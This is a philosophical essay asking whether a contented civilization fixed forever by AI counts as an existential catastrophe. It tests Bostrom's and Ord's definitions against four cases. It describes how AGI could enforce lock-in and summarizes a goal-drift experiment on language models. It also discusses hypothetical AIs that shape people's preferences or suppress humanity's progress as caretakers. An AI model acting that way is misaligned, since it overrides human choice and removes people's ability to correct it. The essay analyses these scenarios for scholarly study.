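# Whether a contented but permanently fixed civilization counts as an existential catastrophe

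## The question, the basic terms and four test cases

Philosophers usually define an existential catastrophe as either the extinction of humanity or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could still achieve. The term is reserved for the worst disasters, and most of the standard examples are plainly terrible, such as a nuclear war after which civilization never returns or a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. But a civilization might also lose most of what it could have achieved without any of its members minding. Suppose an AI makes a civilization's values or technology impossible to change, and the civilization lasts for a very long time with members who have no complaints. The question is whether this counts as an existential catastrophe.

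Whether a contented but permanently fixed civilization counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how one defines the loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as progress that stops early or mature technology put to poor use. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defines it as the destruction of humanity's potential, and has a category for dystopias that people want. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord define it as a large loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

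### Risk, catastrophe and extinction

A catastrophe is an event, and a risk is a chance that the event will happen. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) defines an existential risk as the risk of an existential catastrophe, and treats defining the catastrophe as the whole difficulty. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* describes the distinction between risk and catastrophe, and the one between catastrophe and extinction, as arguably obvious but often overlooked.

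Greaves gives three reasons why extinction is a poor substitute for the wider idea of existential catastrophe. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will stop being able to support life, so only an early extinction could be the disaster. Second, from an impartial point of view, it would matter little if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species or was replaced by other beings with comparable intelligence and sentience. Third, some disasters leave many people alive. A global dictatorship that kept most future people in misery would be about as bad as an early extinction, assuming that early extinction would be enormously bad, which Greaves notes is controversial.

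*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which criticizes the exclusive focus on existential catastrophe, gives an example closer to the puzzle. A superintelligent AI disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas. This case is easy because the future is nearly worthless by stipulation, whereas the value of a contented civilization's future is in dispute.

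### Lock-in and contentment

Lock-in is the fixing of values, institutions or technology so that later change is impossible or very unlikely. Writers have disagreed about which of these two conditions should define it. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) describes lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilization's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, the most detailed study of the subject, avoid that wording because it requires listing who has which options, which is hard to do for beings whose creators made them averse to certain changes. They instead define a feature of the world as locked in at some time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then, and afterwards only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability. They acknowledge that this definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze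 somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected for ages and remains willing to listen.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), gives another reason not to require that change be impossible. Powerful people might keep shaping a society in a certain way forever because they never change their minds, even though they could. MacAskill regards scenarios like this as central to what "lock-in" should cover.

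Contentment here means satisfaction with one's life by one's own standards. A contented life may or may not be a good one. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that its experiences are pleasant. Others think it goes well if the person gets what they want, and still others think some goods, such as the appreciation of beauty, improve a life whether or not the person cares about them. On this last view, a contented person's life can lack something important without the person ever noticing.

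The lock-in can also produce the contentment. MacAskill expects that the population of a dictatorship built with advanced AI would probably endorse the regime, because someone would have designed them to. Such a regime would not need to monitor its citizens.

### How AI could hold a civilization fixed

Regimes that aimed at permanence have so far failed because successors misread the founders, officials followed their own interests, rulers died or neighbors invaded. Nazi Germany, which Hitler said would last a thousand years, lasted twelve. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove each of these causes of change.

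An institution can store its goals in many digital copies and correct errors by majority vote among them. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of corruption, a vote among three goes wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. The chance of failure keeps falling exponentially as copies are added, and adding them takes few resources. But the copies may not fail independently, since a meteorite can destroy every bit in a computer at once, so they have to be kept far apart. An institution could also store an emulated human brain, or an AI that had studied the founders' intentions at length. Either could answer questions that a written constitution leaves open because its drafters never foresaw them.

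A perfect record has no effect unless somebody acts on it. MacAskill's Forethought essay draws on this work to describe a method of enforcement. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and pursue its enforcement, and gives it authority over military and police machines that obey the same constitution. The power stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that encode what a neural network has learned, in several places. From time to time it reloads the original AGI to check that the goals of later versions have not changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

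The reloading matters because a working AI has to keep learning, and learning might shift its goals, a process researchers call drift. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could also reset its systems often, have less-informed copies supervise better-informed ones, or give many copies the same evidence in different orders and compare their verdicts. If an argument still unsettled the systems, the institution could keep them away from it. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical inquiry, and then all technological and social change, so that no situation arose in which it was unclear how to apply the old values. An institution might therefore halt technology only because that is the surest way to protect some other goal.

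Technology could also keep the turnover of rulers from changing a society's values. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Less radically, medicine might end aging, or each generation might design the next to share its values. How much this would add to a regime's stability is unclear. Finnveden and colleagues report one scholar's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without aging. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and ending aging would not by itself extend their rule much.

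AI would do more to make a regime permanent if the regime had no rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on far fewer supporters, and that a world government would face no competing states. A permanent order does not strictly require a single ruler. Two powers could have AI enforce a treaty that persisted even if both came to regret it, and a balance among many powers could also last if defending territory became much easier than attacking it.

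None of this has to be in place on the first day. A government that can secure itself for ten years may use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a completely stagnant society could last that long. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. A civilization that never leaves Earth has less time, because changes in the Sun will probably kill off complex life in one to two billion years.

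### Doubts about such stability

These claims are mostly about what is feasible, not what is likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* goes further and rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction. Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this may be the most important century in history, conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". Later work by Finnveden and colleagues filled in much of the detail, but they are less sure that AI systems would acquire and keep the intended goals than that the goals could survive in storage. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

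The economist Robin Hanson, the main skeptic, objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values change a great deal, and software is immortal, yet it rots. This comparison has limits. Firms change partly because their staff leave and have aims of their own, and an institution able to reload its original decision-makers avoids that problem. But software often fails because everything around it has changed, and reloading the original does not fix that. The institution would have to keep up with its surroundings or freeze them as well.

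Hanson also doubts that any one power will take over the world. That objection is harder to answer, because Finnveden and colleagues largely assume a dominant institution and then ask whether it could last. He also expects alien competitors to arrive in roughly a billion years, so "forever" would be the wrong word even if one power did take over.

Another doubt is that any society that thinks hard enough about ethics may end up with much the same values. Finnveden and colleagues accept that, if so, only institutions that refused to pursue some lines of thought could lock in arbitrary values.

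Experiments on current kinds of AI bear indirectly on drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio, told them to maximize profit, and used messages and news to pressure them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, the models from 2025 held to the goal almost perfectly, while an older and weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted. The researchers then had the newer models continue for ten steps from the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and several of them drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment. In another test, two models made the opposite error and kept pursuing their old goal after the researchers had replaced it in their instructions.

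Forty steps of simulated trading are weak evidence about a million years of government. Still, the inherited drift is relevant to one part of the proposed system, the briefing of freshly reset judges. These judges have no history of their own, but somebody must brief them on the situation, and a briefing can carry the errors of whoever compiled it. This is presumably why Finnveden and colleagues want many copies with different briefings.

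*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how a state might guarantee the conduct of its AI systems, considers a rule under which each system refuses to help build a successor unless the successor carries the same guarantee. Steering one system reliably is already difficult, and steering many generations of them would presumably be harder. A civilization that stopped improving its AI would avoid this problem, but it would stagnate.

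### Expected value

If a locked-in civilization might still change, judging its prospects means averaging over its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For two outcomes worth v₁ and v₂, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂. Suppose a contented civilization has a 99 percent chance of staying as it is, which is worth 10 units, and a 1 percent chance of escaping to a future worth 1,000. Its expected value is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9, and slightly more than half of that comes from the unlikely escape. If the chance of escape were 0.1 percent, the expected value would fall to 10.99, although daily life in the civilization would be the same.

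Expected value can differ sharply from the value that eventually results. Greaves considers an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks permanent. If we judge catastrophes by how things turn out, we cannot yet be certain that this is one, because the regime might still collapse. Judging by expected value requires only the probabilities at the time of the takeover.

### The four test cases

Each of the following cases puts pressure on a different part of the definitions.

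- **The Earthbound case.** An AI keeps a billion contented people on Earth for a billion years and blocks further technological change. The case isolates halted technology.
- **The mature case.** A technologically mature civilization of very many happy minds, with its founders' values fixed by AI and one important good missing. Technological maturity is Bostrom's term for capabilities close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved, so what this case isolates is the missing good.
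- **The shaped-preferences case.** This is the Earthbound case, except that people are content because the AI formed their preferences to suit the arrangement. Only the source of the contentment differs.
- **The open-door case.** Nothing prevents the civilization from changing course, but its satisfied members never will. Here the issue is unwillingness as against inability.

In the Earthbound case, a billion people are alive at any time for a billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, a spacefaring civilization could reach about 10²² star systems.

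## Bostrom: progress that stops early, or mature technology put to poor use

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) introduced the term "existential risk" for a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition does not depend on how anyone feels about the outcome. It also does not specify what the potential is for, so one has to look at the kinds of disaster he had in mind.

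### Crunches and shrieks

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds. In a bang, humanity suddenly goes extinct. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and far longer lives. In a shriek, humanity reaches a form of posthumanity that covers only a very narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization slowly and irrevocably loses almost everything of value.

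A contented locked-in future could be a crunch or a shriek, depending on its technology. One of Bostrom's crunches is a static world order, in which a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world when surveillance or mind control can protect a government against any uprising. The government then permanently keeps technology below the posthuman level. Bostrom cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a well-known scenario of this type. Most citizens in the novel like their lives, because the state conditions them from infancy and supplies a drug for any remaining unhappiness. The halt in progress is enough to make the scenario a crunch, and Bostrom does not mention the citizens' contentment as either mitigating or aggravating.

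One shriek is a stable world government that has mature technology and chooses to realize only a very small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. Bostrom suggests that a small group could found such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and selected its goals. The world might then reflect the peculiar values of the AI's owners or designers, and whether this was a shriek would depend on those values. The scenario is very close to the mature case, and Bostrom already acknowledged the difficulty that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable.

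### The 2013 definition and its four classes

Bostrom later added the word "desirable" to the definition itself. *The Future of Humanity* (2009), his essay on long-run scenarios, already describes the potential at stake as one for "desirable development". He gives the fullest version in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth too early, or to bring about the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Greaves observes that, strictly, this defines the risk and not the catastrophe, but the catastrophe is plainly the outcome that the risk threatens to bring about.

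Technological maturity also took over the role that posthumanity had played in 2002. A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and its control over nature are close to the maximum that anyone could feasibly achieve, given enough time and no disasters. Bostrom expects that such a civilization could settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and create minds that run on computers. He then distinguishes four classes of existential risk by what happens before or after that point:

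- In human extinction, humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- In flawed realization, humanity does become technologically mature, but the civilization that results is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

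Bostrom's category of subsequent ruination would cover a technologically mature civilization that started out open to change and locked in bad values much later. He sets this category aside for practical purposes, because people today can do nothing about it except help humanity reach maturity in good shape.

### Plateauing

Stagnation can take the form of a collapse from which civilization never recovers, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, or a plateau, in which progress levels off far below technological maturity and stays there. The plateau is the form that matters for contented civilizations, because it involves no collapse. Bostrom suggests in a note that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation, meaning control of people's moods or motives through their brain chemistry, might make a regime in such a civilization impossible to overthrow. He mentions these techniques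 as ways of holding power, but a regime that could adjust its subjects' brain chemistry could presumably also make them content, and would have good reason to.

Bostrom does not think plateaus are likely. According to *The Future of Humanity*, anyone who predicts that humanity will choose to stop has to explain how enough people come to want this, how the decision reaches every country and underground movement, and how it survives for tens of thousands of years or more. If the chance of a breakout stayed at one in a million per century, a plateau would have only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a billion years. For a plateau to last, that chance has to fall toward zero fast enough. If it began at 1 percent and halved every century, the total chance of a breakout would stay below 2 percent however long the plateau went on. The risk would fall in this way under a regime that uses each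 period of security to arrange a longer one, as MacAskill imagines.

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objects that the word "permanent" excludes a civilization that is crippled for billions of years and then recovers. This objection hardly affects the Earthbound case. Bostrom notes that a stagnant humanity might not survive once the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. If it didn't, the people in the Earthbound case would die out without reaching technological maturity, so in his terms their extinction would be premature, even after a billion years.

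### Flawed realization and the missing ingredient

Both adverbs in "dismally and irremediably flawed" have technical meanings. A flaw is irremediable if nobody can feasibly correct it later. A civilization is dismally flawed if it permits only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realized, so even a cheerful civilization can be dismally flawed if something vastly better was available. Bostrom does not say how small the part has to be. He counts humanity as an existential success if it realizes a reasonably large part of its potential before the universe runs down, which leaves a wide range of outcomes between the two.

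A flawed realization is "ephemeral" if humanity puts mature technology to good use at first but the arrangement is bound to degenerate, for example because humanity splits into warring factions. It is "unconsummated" if humanity never puts the technology to good use. A contented locked-in future would be unconsummated, since by stipulation it does not degenerate. Bostrom's examples of unconsummated realization range from severe to mild. In the most severe, machines without consciousness might replace biological minds, leaving a rich and capable civilization with nobody there to enjoy it. In milder cases, there might be some consciousness but much less than a better use of resources would have produced, or a great many minds that are far less happy than they could have been. In the mildest, a civilization has "vast numbers of very happy minds" but lacks some other crucial ingredient that the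 best possible future would contain.

The mature case follows this last example and adds that an AI has made the omission permanent. Bostrom does not name the missing ingredient, but its absence has to remove most of the attainable value, because a future can fall short of the maximum without being dismally flawed. Suppose the value of a future is the sum of ten equally important goods, and one of them is missing. The civilization still realizes 90 percent of what it could have, so its future is not dismally flawed. If the goods multiply instead, so that each is worth little without the others, the same omission leaves almost nothing. Bostrom calls the ingredient "crucial", so he probably meant one that the other goods depend on in this way.

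Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom remarks that if helping animals that suffer in the wild is an important value, then a mature civilization that failed to help them could count as a flawed realization. Its own members might be perfectly happy, and asking them about their lives would not reveal the flaw.

Asking everyone in advance would not help either. As part of an argument about moral uncertainty, Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they would still face the serious existential risk of choosing a future that seemed the most desirable but was dismally flawed. The usual worries about AI do not apply to the genie, since it does exactly what people ask and nobody is in conflict. An AI that faithfully preserved its founders' values would be such a genie. The satisfaction of later generations would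 be poor evidence that the founders had chosen well, because those generations would have grown up in the future the founders chose.

### Descriptive and evaluative tests

Bostrom says that extinction and permanent stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a value judgment. The concept of existential risk is therefore partly evaluative, and he compares it to the concept of democracy. A jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but classifying some other things may require taking a stand on a normative question.

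Judging the Earthbound case does not seem to require a view about what makes a future good. Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, so it stagnates, however its people feel and even if a modest, happy life on Earth were the best life there is. In the mature case, two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about the verdict. A hedonist who learned that the minds were about as numerous and happy as they could be would conclude that nothing crucial was missing. Someone who thought a good future also needed knowledge, beauty or justice might conclude that most of the value had been lost.

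A descriptive criterion can still rest on a disputed choice. Torres points out that people disagree about what would fulfill humanity's potential. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, have in mind growth in things such as productivity and information processing. An anarcho-primitivist might say that life will reach its full potential when humanity goes back to hunting and gathering. Others would measure progress by happiness, as Bhutan does, and by that measure the Earthbound civilization might have nothing left to achieve. Torres thinks no facts could settle the dispute.

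Someone who rejects technological maturity as the yardstick therefore has no reason to regard stagnation as a loss of potential, though they can recognize stagnation just as easily. Bostrom uses this yardstick because he thinks a civilization that reaches maturity in good condition has a good chance of realizing enormous value. Maturity thus serves as a stand-in for value. Greaves describes a similar general strategy, in which a writer replaces evaluative language with a description that seems to pick out the important cases. Greaves notes that the description may match those cases less closely for someone with different beliefs. One would expect maturity and value to diverge in the Earthbound case, because its people lack the technology but claim to have the value.

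### The superintelligent caretaker

Whether the Earthbound case is really stagnation depends on the AI that runs it. Bostrom says in a note that a civilization is mature if it could easily and quickly develop and deploy the relevant technologies "should it decide to do so", even if it has not built them yet, and that a sufficiently powerful civilization of superintelligent machines would already qualify. He defines "humanity" as all Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. An advanced AI fits this definition. It does not have to be conscious, since one of his examples of humanity reaching maturity and then wasting it is a civilization of machines without consciousness.

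Suppose the AI in the Earthbound case is a superintelligent caretaker. It could send probes to the stars within a few years, but it uses its abilities only to keep a billion people content and their technology simple. Earth-originating intelligent life has mature technology available, so it is not stagnating in Bostrom's sense. If this is an existential catastrophe, it must be a flawed realization, and to decide whether it is one, we have to judge how much of the attainable value has been lost.

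Bostrom noticed an early form of this problem in 2002, when he considered a badly programmed superintelligence that decided to hold humanity back indefinitely. He wrote that the outcome would be a shriek unless the superintelligence was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself. (He calls the limited version a whimper, but the remark is in his discussion of crunches and makes more sense if he meant a crunch.) Later, in *The Future of Humanity*, he doubts that anyone could enforce a permanent halt without changing the human condition so much that the result would be posthuman anyway. His examples are global mind control and intensive surveillance.

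Bostrom also describes a small human population that lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem and has great technological capabilities it does not use. He classes this as a flawed realization, and uses it to show that some value judgments are uncontroversial. If the people were content and the ecosystem healthy, the scenario would look much like the caretaker's Earth, and the judgment would become controversial.

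The caretaker would stop people from developing the technology, but that does not settle whether it is available, because Bostrom's condition is about the whole civilization, which includes the caretaker. When one part of a civilization blocks another, it is unclear what it would mean for "the civilization" to decide anything, and his note does not cover such a conflict. The problem would not arise with a more limited AI that could detect and suppress research but not do any itself. Nobody would then have mature technology within reach, and the Earthbound case would simply be stagnation. Such a system might have trouble lasting a billion years, though, since it would have to cope with asteroids, epidemics and clever dissidents, and the better an AI is at keeping the arrangement going, the more likely it is to be a caretaker.

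Even when reclassified, the civilization may still count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom assumes for simplicity that the value of lives adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. On that assumption, a billion people on one planet are a tiny part of what was possible. But a critic who thinks that extra lives add little value can now dispute the verdict in Bostrom's own terms, which wasn't possible while the case counted as stagnation.

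### Whether contentment is compatible with "crushing" harm

Bostrom also classifies risks by scope and severity, and his severity scale fits contented civilizations badly. Scope runs from a single person up to "pan-generational" risks, which affect all or almost all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. An existential risk has to be at least pan-generational and at least crushing, and a crushing harm is one that causes death or "a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life". The people in the Earthbound case live out their lives and enjoy them, so it is not obvious that they have suffered a crushing harm.

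If a reduction means that life gets worse than it was before, the Earthbound case involves no reduction, because the Earthbound people might well live better than people do now, with less disease and no poverty. On this reading Bostrom's grid and his classes contradict each other, because the case belongs to the class of permanent stagnation but is not severe enough on the grid to be an existential catastrophe.

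A reduction could also mean that life is worse than it would otherwise have been. Mature technology might give people lives of unlimited length, and Bostrom argues that the amount of life open to such beings would depend on the physical resources they controlled. By comparison, a contented century on Earth is a drastic loss for the person who lives it, even if they don't know it. Bostrom almost certainly intends this reading. He says without exception that stagnation, like extinction, would involve "pan-generational crushing", and right after presenting the grid he restates existential risk as a failure to realize potential, as if the two were equivalent. But on this reading "crushing" no longer means what it seems to mean. He defines an endurable harm as one that does not completely ruin quality of life, and few people would call a long and happy life ruined because a much longer one was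 possible.

Bostrom's 2002 wording was harder to reconcile with contented victims. He called the top level of severity "terminal" and applied it to people whom a disaster kills, or cripples so badly that they lose most of their potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". Contented people already live that sort of life. In the shaped-preferences case, the AI could even prevent a terminal outcome by lowering people's aspirations. Bostrom can hardly have wanted that result, since one of his examples of a terminal outcome is permanent enslavement. It would be strange to exempt slaves who had learned to want nothing else. Perhaps the aspirations that count are those people had before the disaster. By 2008, in a version that Torres quotes, the test was quality of life instead of aspirations.

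In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) also argues that the scale is confusing because it calls some outcomes "terminal" even though people can survive them. Torres would reserve that word for actual endings and treat survivable disasters as a matter of degree, while still calling the very worst of them existential. The argument for including them is that a permanent global tyranny could rule out future lives worth living as effectively as annihilation would. That argument does not extend to the Earthbound case, because contented lives are presumably worth living. Including that case requires arguing that the lost development is itself a grave enough harm.

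### Catastrophes that need not be bad

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom says that being bad all things considered is "not part of the definition" of an existential catastrophe. He counts every premature extinction as one, even though some would be fairly benign on certain theories of value. An existential catastrophe might even be beneficial if it forestalled a worse one. This is a change from 2002, when Bostrom held that the voluntary extinction of humanity should not count as an existential disaster if it really were better not to exist.

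A defender of the Earthbound civilization could therefore accept Bostrom's label and deny that anything regrettable has happened. They might say that Earth under a caretaker is as good as life gets, or that humanity would otherwise have destroyed itself within a century. Bostrom would probably reject the first claim, but his definition rules out neither. He does think it reasonable to suppose that existential catastrophes are usually bad. Without that supposition, maxipok, his rule of thumb to maximize the probability of avoiding them, would have little point.

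Bostrom's main reason for the supposition is the number of lives at stake. His smallest estimate, at least 10¹⁶ lives on Earth, matches the population of the Earthbound case. The others are lower bounds for a civilization that leaves Earth. For biological humans, he assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years. For minds that run on computers, he estimates how much computation the stars could power and divides that by the amount a human brain needs.

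| Future considered | Bostrom's estimate | Fraction of those lives in the Earthbound case |
|---|---|---|
| Humans on Earth only | at least 10¹⁶ lives | all |
| Biological humans in the reachable universe | 10³⁴ years of life, or about 10³² lives of a century | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| Minds running on computers | 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives | 1 in 10³⁶ |

Bostrom argues that an existential catastrophe would be an enormous loss even on the smallest estimate, because more than 10¹⁶ lives would be lost. That is true of an extinction today, but in the Earthbound case all of those lives take place. If the Earthbound civilization has lost anything, it is the lives it could have had in space and on computers, or the further improvements to life on Earth that new technology would have brought. On the largest estimate, the loss is so great that the quality of the contented lives could hardly make up for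 it. For those lives to amount to even 1 percent of the attainable value, each would have to be worth 10³⁴ times as much as one of the lives on computers. But this calculation only matters to people who accept that lives on computers have value, and that more good lives make a future better in proportion to their number.

### Bostrom's verdicts on the four cases

On Bostrom's account, the Earthbound case is an existential catastrophe. If the AI is limited, the case is permanent stagnation, and the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's values. If the AI is a superintelligent caretaker, the case is a flawed realization, and the verdict depends on his assumption that the values of individual lives add together.

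Whether the mature case is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition depends on the theory of value applied. Because the founders' values are fixed, any flaw is irremediable, so the remaining question is whether the missing good makes up most of what the civilization could have achieved. Its members' happiness counts in its favor on most theories of value, but Bostrom's example of the happy minds shows that he does not consider happiness sufficient.

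The shaped-preferences case gets the same verdict as the Earthbound case. Where the test is descriptive, neither people's contentment nor its origin matters. The origin could matter if the AI is a caretaker, because someone judging how much value the civilization contains might give less weight to satisfaction that the AI had produced. That would only strengthen a verdict that the numbers already support.

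The open-door case is the most awkward. If the civilization is far from technological maturity and never goes further, it counts as stagnation, because Bostrom's criterion is that humanity never reaches maturity, for whatever reason. In *The Future of Humanity*, he considers unwillingness as one explanation for a plateau. But if its members could have mature technology soon after deciding that they wanted it, they are already mature, and their future is a catastrophe only if it is irremediably flawed. Its flaws are not irremediable in the ordinary sense, since nothing stops them from fixing them. Yet Bostrom counts the civilization of machines without consciousness as a flawed realization, even though the machines could presumably create conscious minds if they decided to. Perhaps a flaw is irremediable when nobody will ever want to remove it. If not, his definition oddly implies that satisfied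 people with simple technology who never try to improve it are an existential catastrophe, while equally satisfied people who could set out for the stars next year, but never will, are not.

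## Ord: destroyed potential and dystopias that people want

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), describes existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is the destruction itself. This definition does not mention technological maturity, so it does not split the open-door case in two, as Bostrom's does. Unlike Bostrom, Ord doesn't list extinction separately, because an extinct species has no potential left. The short definition does not contain the word "permanent", but the book's introduction uses it, and in a later paper, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord writes of "irrevocably destroying" the potential.

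Greaves considers Bostrom's and Ord's definitions essentially equivalent, and they classify most disasters the same way. But Ord's has no descriptive test for stagnation, so judging the Earthbound case under it requires knowing how good the remaining futures are compared with those humanity could otherwise have had.

### Locked into a bad set of futures

Ord understands potential in terms of all the futures that remain open to humanity. A passage that Michael Aird quotes in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* makes clear that this includes everything humanity could eventually achieve, even by means that nobody has invented yet. Losing potential, Ord writes, "means getting locked into a bad set of futures". He sorts existential catastrophes by what the lock-in fixes:

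- Extinction fixes a world without humans.
- Unrecoverable collapse fixes a world without civilization.
- Unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilization intact, but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book of the same name, Ord pictures humanity's possible futures as a huge cloud of paths. Extinction shrinks the cloud to a single path, because humans make no more choices. Collapse leaves a few meager options, and dystopia leaves humanity stuck in a bad corner of the cloud. A contented, permanently fixed civilization has neither gone extinct nor collapsed, so if it is one of Ord's catastrophes at all, it must be a dystopia.

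Ord holds that an existential catastrophe happens when potential is lost, which may be long before any harm occurs. Convergence Analysis quotes his remark that if people today all but locked in a climate disaster for the distant future, the existential catastrophe would be happening now. By the same reasoning, the catastrophe in the Earthbound case would happen on the day the AI's control became irreversible. People might celebrate that day, and the next billion years would be only the consequences of the catastrophe.

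### Dystopias by who wants them

Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias into three types by how many of their inhabitants want them. A dystopia is undesired if none do, enforced if some do, and desired if most do. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, an online forum for the effective altruism movement, summarizes this division.

Enforced dystopias are the familiar kind, and the entry cites *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as an example. Undesired dystopias are more plausible than they first seem, because groups can coordinate very badly. The entry uses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a society has two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate this system, but they comply because they would be killed if they stopped.

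Ord gives three examples of desired dystopias he considers plausible, which Convergence Analysis and Aird both quote. In the first, a world never recognizes some important harm or injustice and so perpetuates it. In the second, a world permanently commits to one fundamentalist religion. In the third, people choose to replace themselves with successors that are worth far less than they realize, such as machines that cannot feel anything.

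Ord's examples are less cheerful than the Earthbound case. The first has victims, even if the people in charge don't notice them. Aird suggests that these could be wild animals that humans spread to other planets, or digital minds whose suffering nobody takes seriously. The third has no contented inhabitants, because the people who wanted that world chose to be replaced by machines that have no experiences. Of the four test cases, the mature case is closest to these examples, since its founders may have unknowingly left out an important good.

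Wanting an arrangement is also different from being content under it. The followers of a harsh religion may want to live by it and still be miserable. Other people may be content under an arrangement they would reject if they understood it. Suppose the Earthbound people do not know that an AI is blocking new technology, and would object if they found out. Then they live in an enforced dystopia, even though they are content. The AI could turn it into a desired dystopia by educating a few generations to approve of the ban, or by shaping their preferences directly, as in the shaped-preferences case. Ord's division depends on whether people want the arrangement, regardless of how they came to want it.

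One example from an online discussion of Ord's category is much closer to the contented case. Humanity decides that letting nature run its course is extremely valuable, so it becomes the caretaker of Earth, disturbs the planet as little as possible and never spreads to other stars. The people may be happy, and may live this way for a very long time. The commenter who suggested the example called it speculative, and thought it could be a desired dystopia if humanity could otherwise have done something far better.

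The human caretakers would deny that there was anything far better to do. They need not be wrong about any fact, and no AI has to deceive them or hold them back. They could make the same decision without any special love of nature if they believed, for instance, that adding more happy people does not make the world better. If everyone came to believe this and acted on it, anyone who rejected the belief would have to say that general acceptance of a philosophical view was an existential catastrophe.

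It might be that nobody living through such a catastrophe would recognize it as one. Aird makes this point about desired dystopias in general, and adds that they need not be global catastrophes in the usual sense, which requires about ten million deaths or an enormous economic loss. Extinction and collapse, by contrast, would almost certainly involve both.

### How terrible a dystopia has to be

Ord's phrase "little or no value" does not obviously describe the Earthbound case. About a hundred billion people have lived so far, according to the Future of Life Institute interview. The Earthbound civilization would contain a hundred thousand times as many lives, all of them contented. If those lives are good, the civilization would contain more value than all of human history to date.

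But Ord seems to mean little value compared with what was possible. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he says that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilization, anything that simply locks in that state would be an existential catastrophe. His example is irrevocably giving up further technological progress. He concedes that it may seem strange to call something a catastrophe merely because it falls far short of the best, and compares it to parents' deciding not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but may have lost most of what adult life could have offered.

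Ord also tells the Future of Life Institute that a world where everyone lived as well as the luckiest people do today, with very little injustice or suffering, would be "only a lower bound on what we could achieve". Classical utilitarianism holds that one should bring about as much happiness as possible. According to the EA Forum entry, a world that permanently gave everyone the life of a privileged citizen of a rich country might be a dystopia on this view, because most of the attainable value would never exist.

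So the Earthbound case can be a dystopia in Ord's sense without being terrible in the ordinary sense. One could also say that "terrible" describes only typical dystopias, and that a pleasant but permanent plateau is an existential catastrophe that fits his three outcomes poorly. Either way, it is an existential catastrophe. That would change only if Ord meant that a dystopia must be terrible in absolute terms, which his remarks about locking in the present make unlikely.

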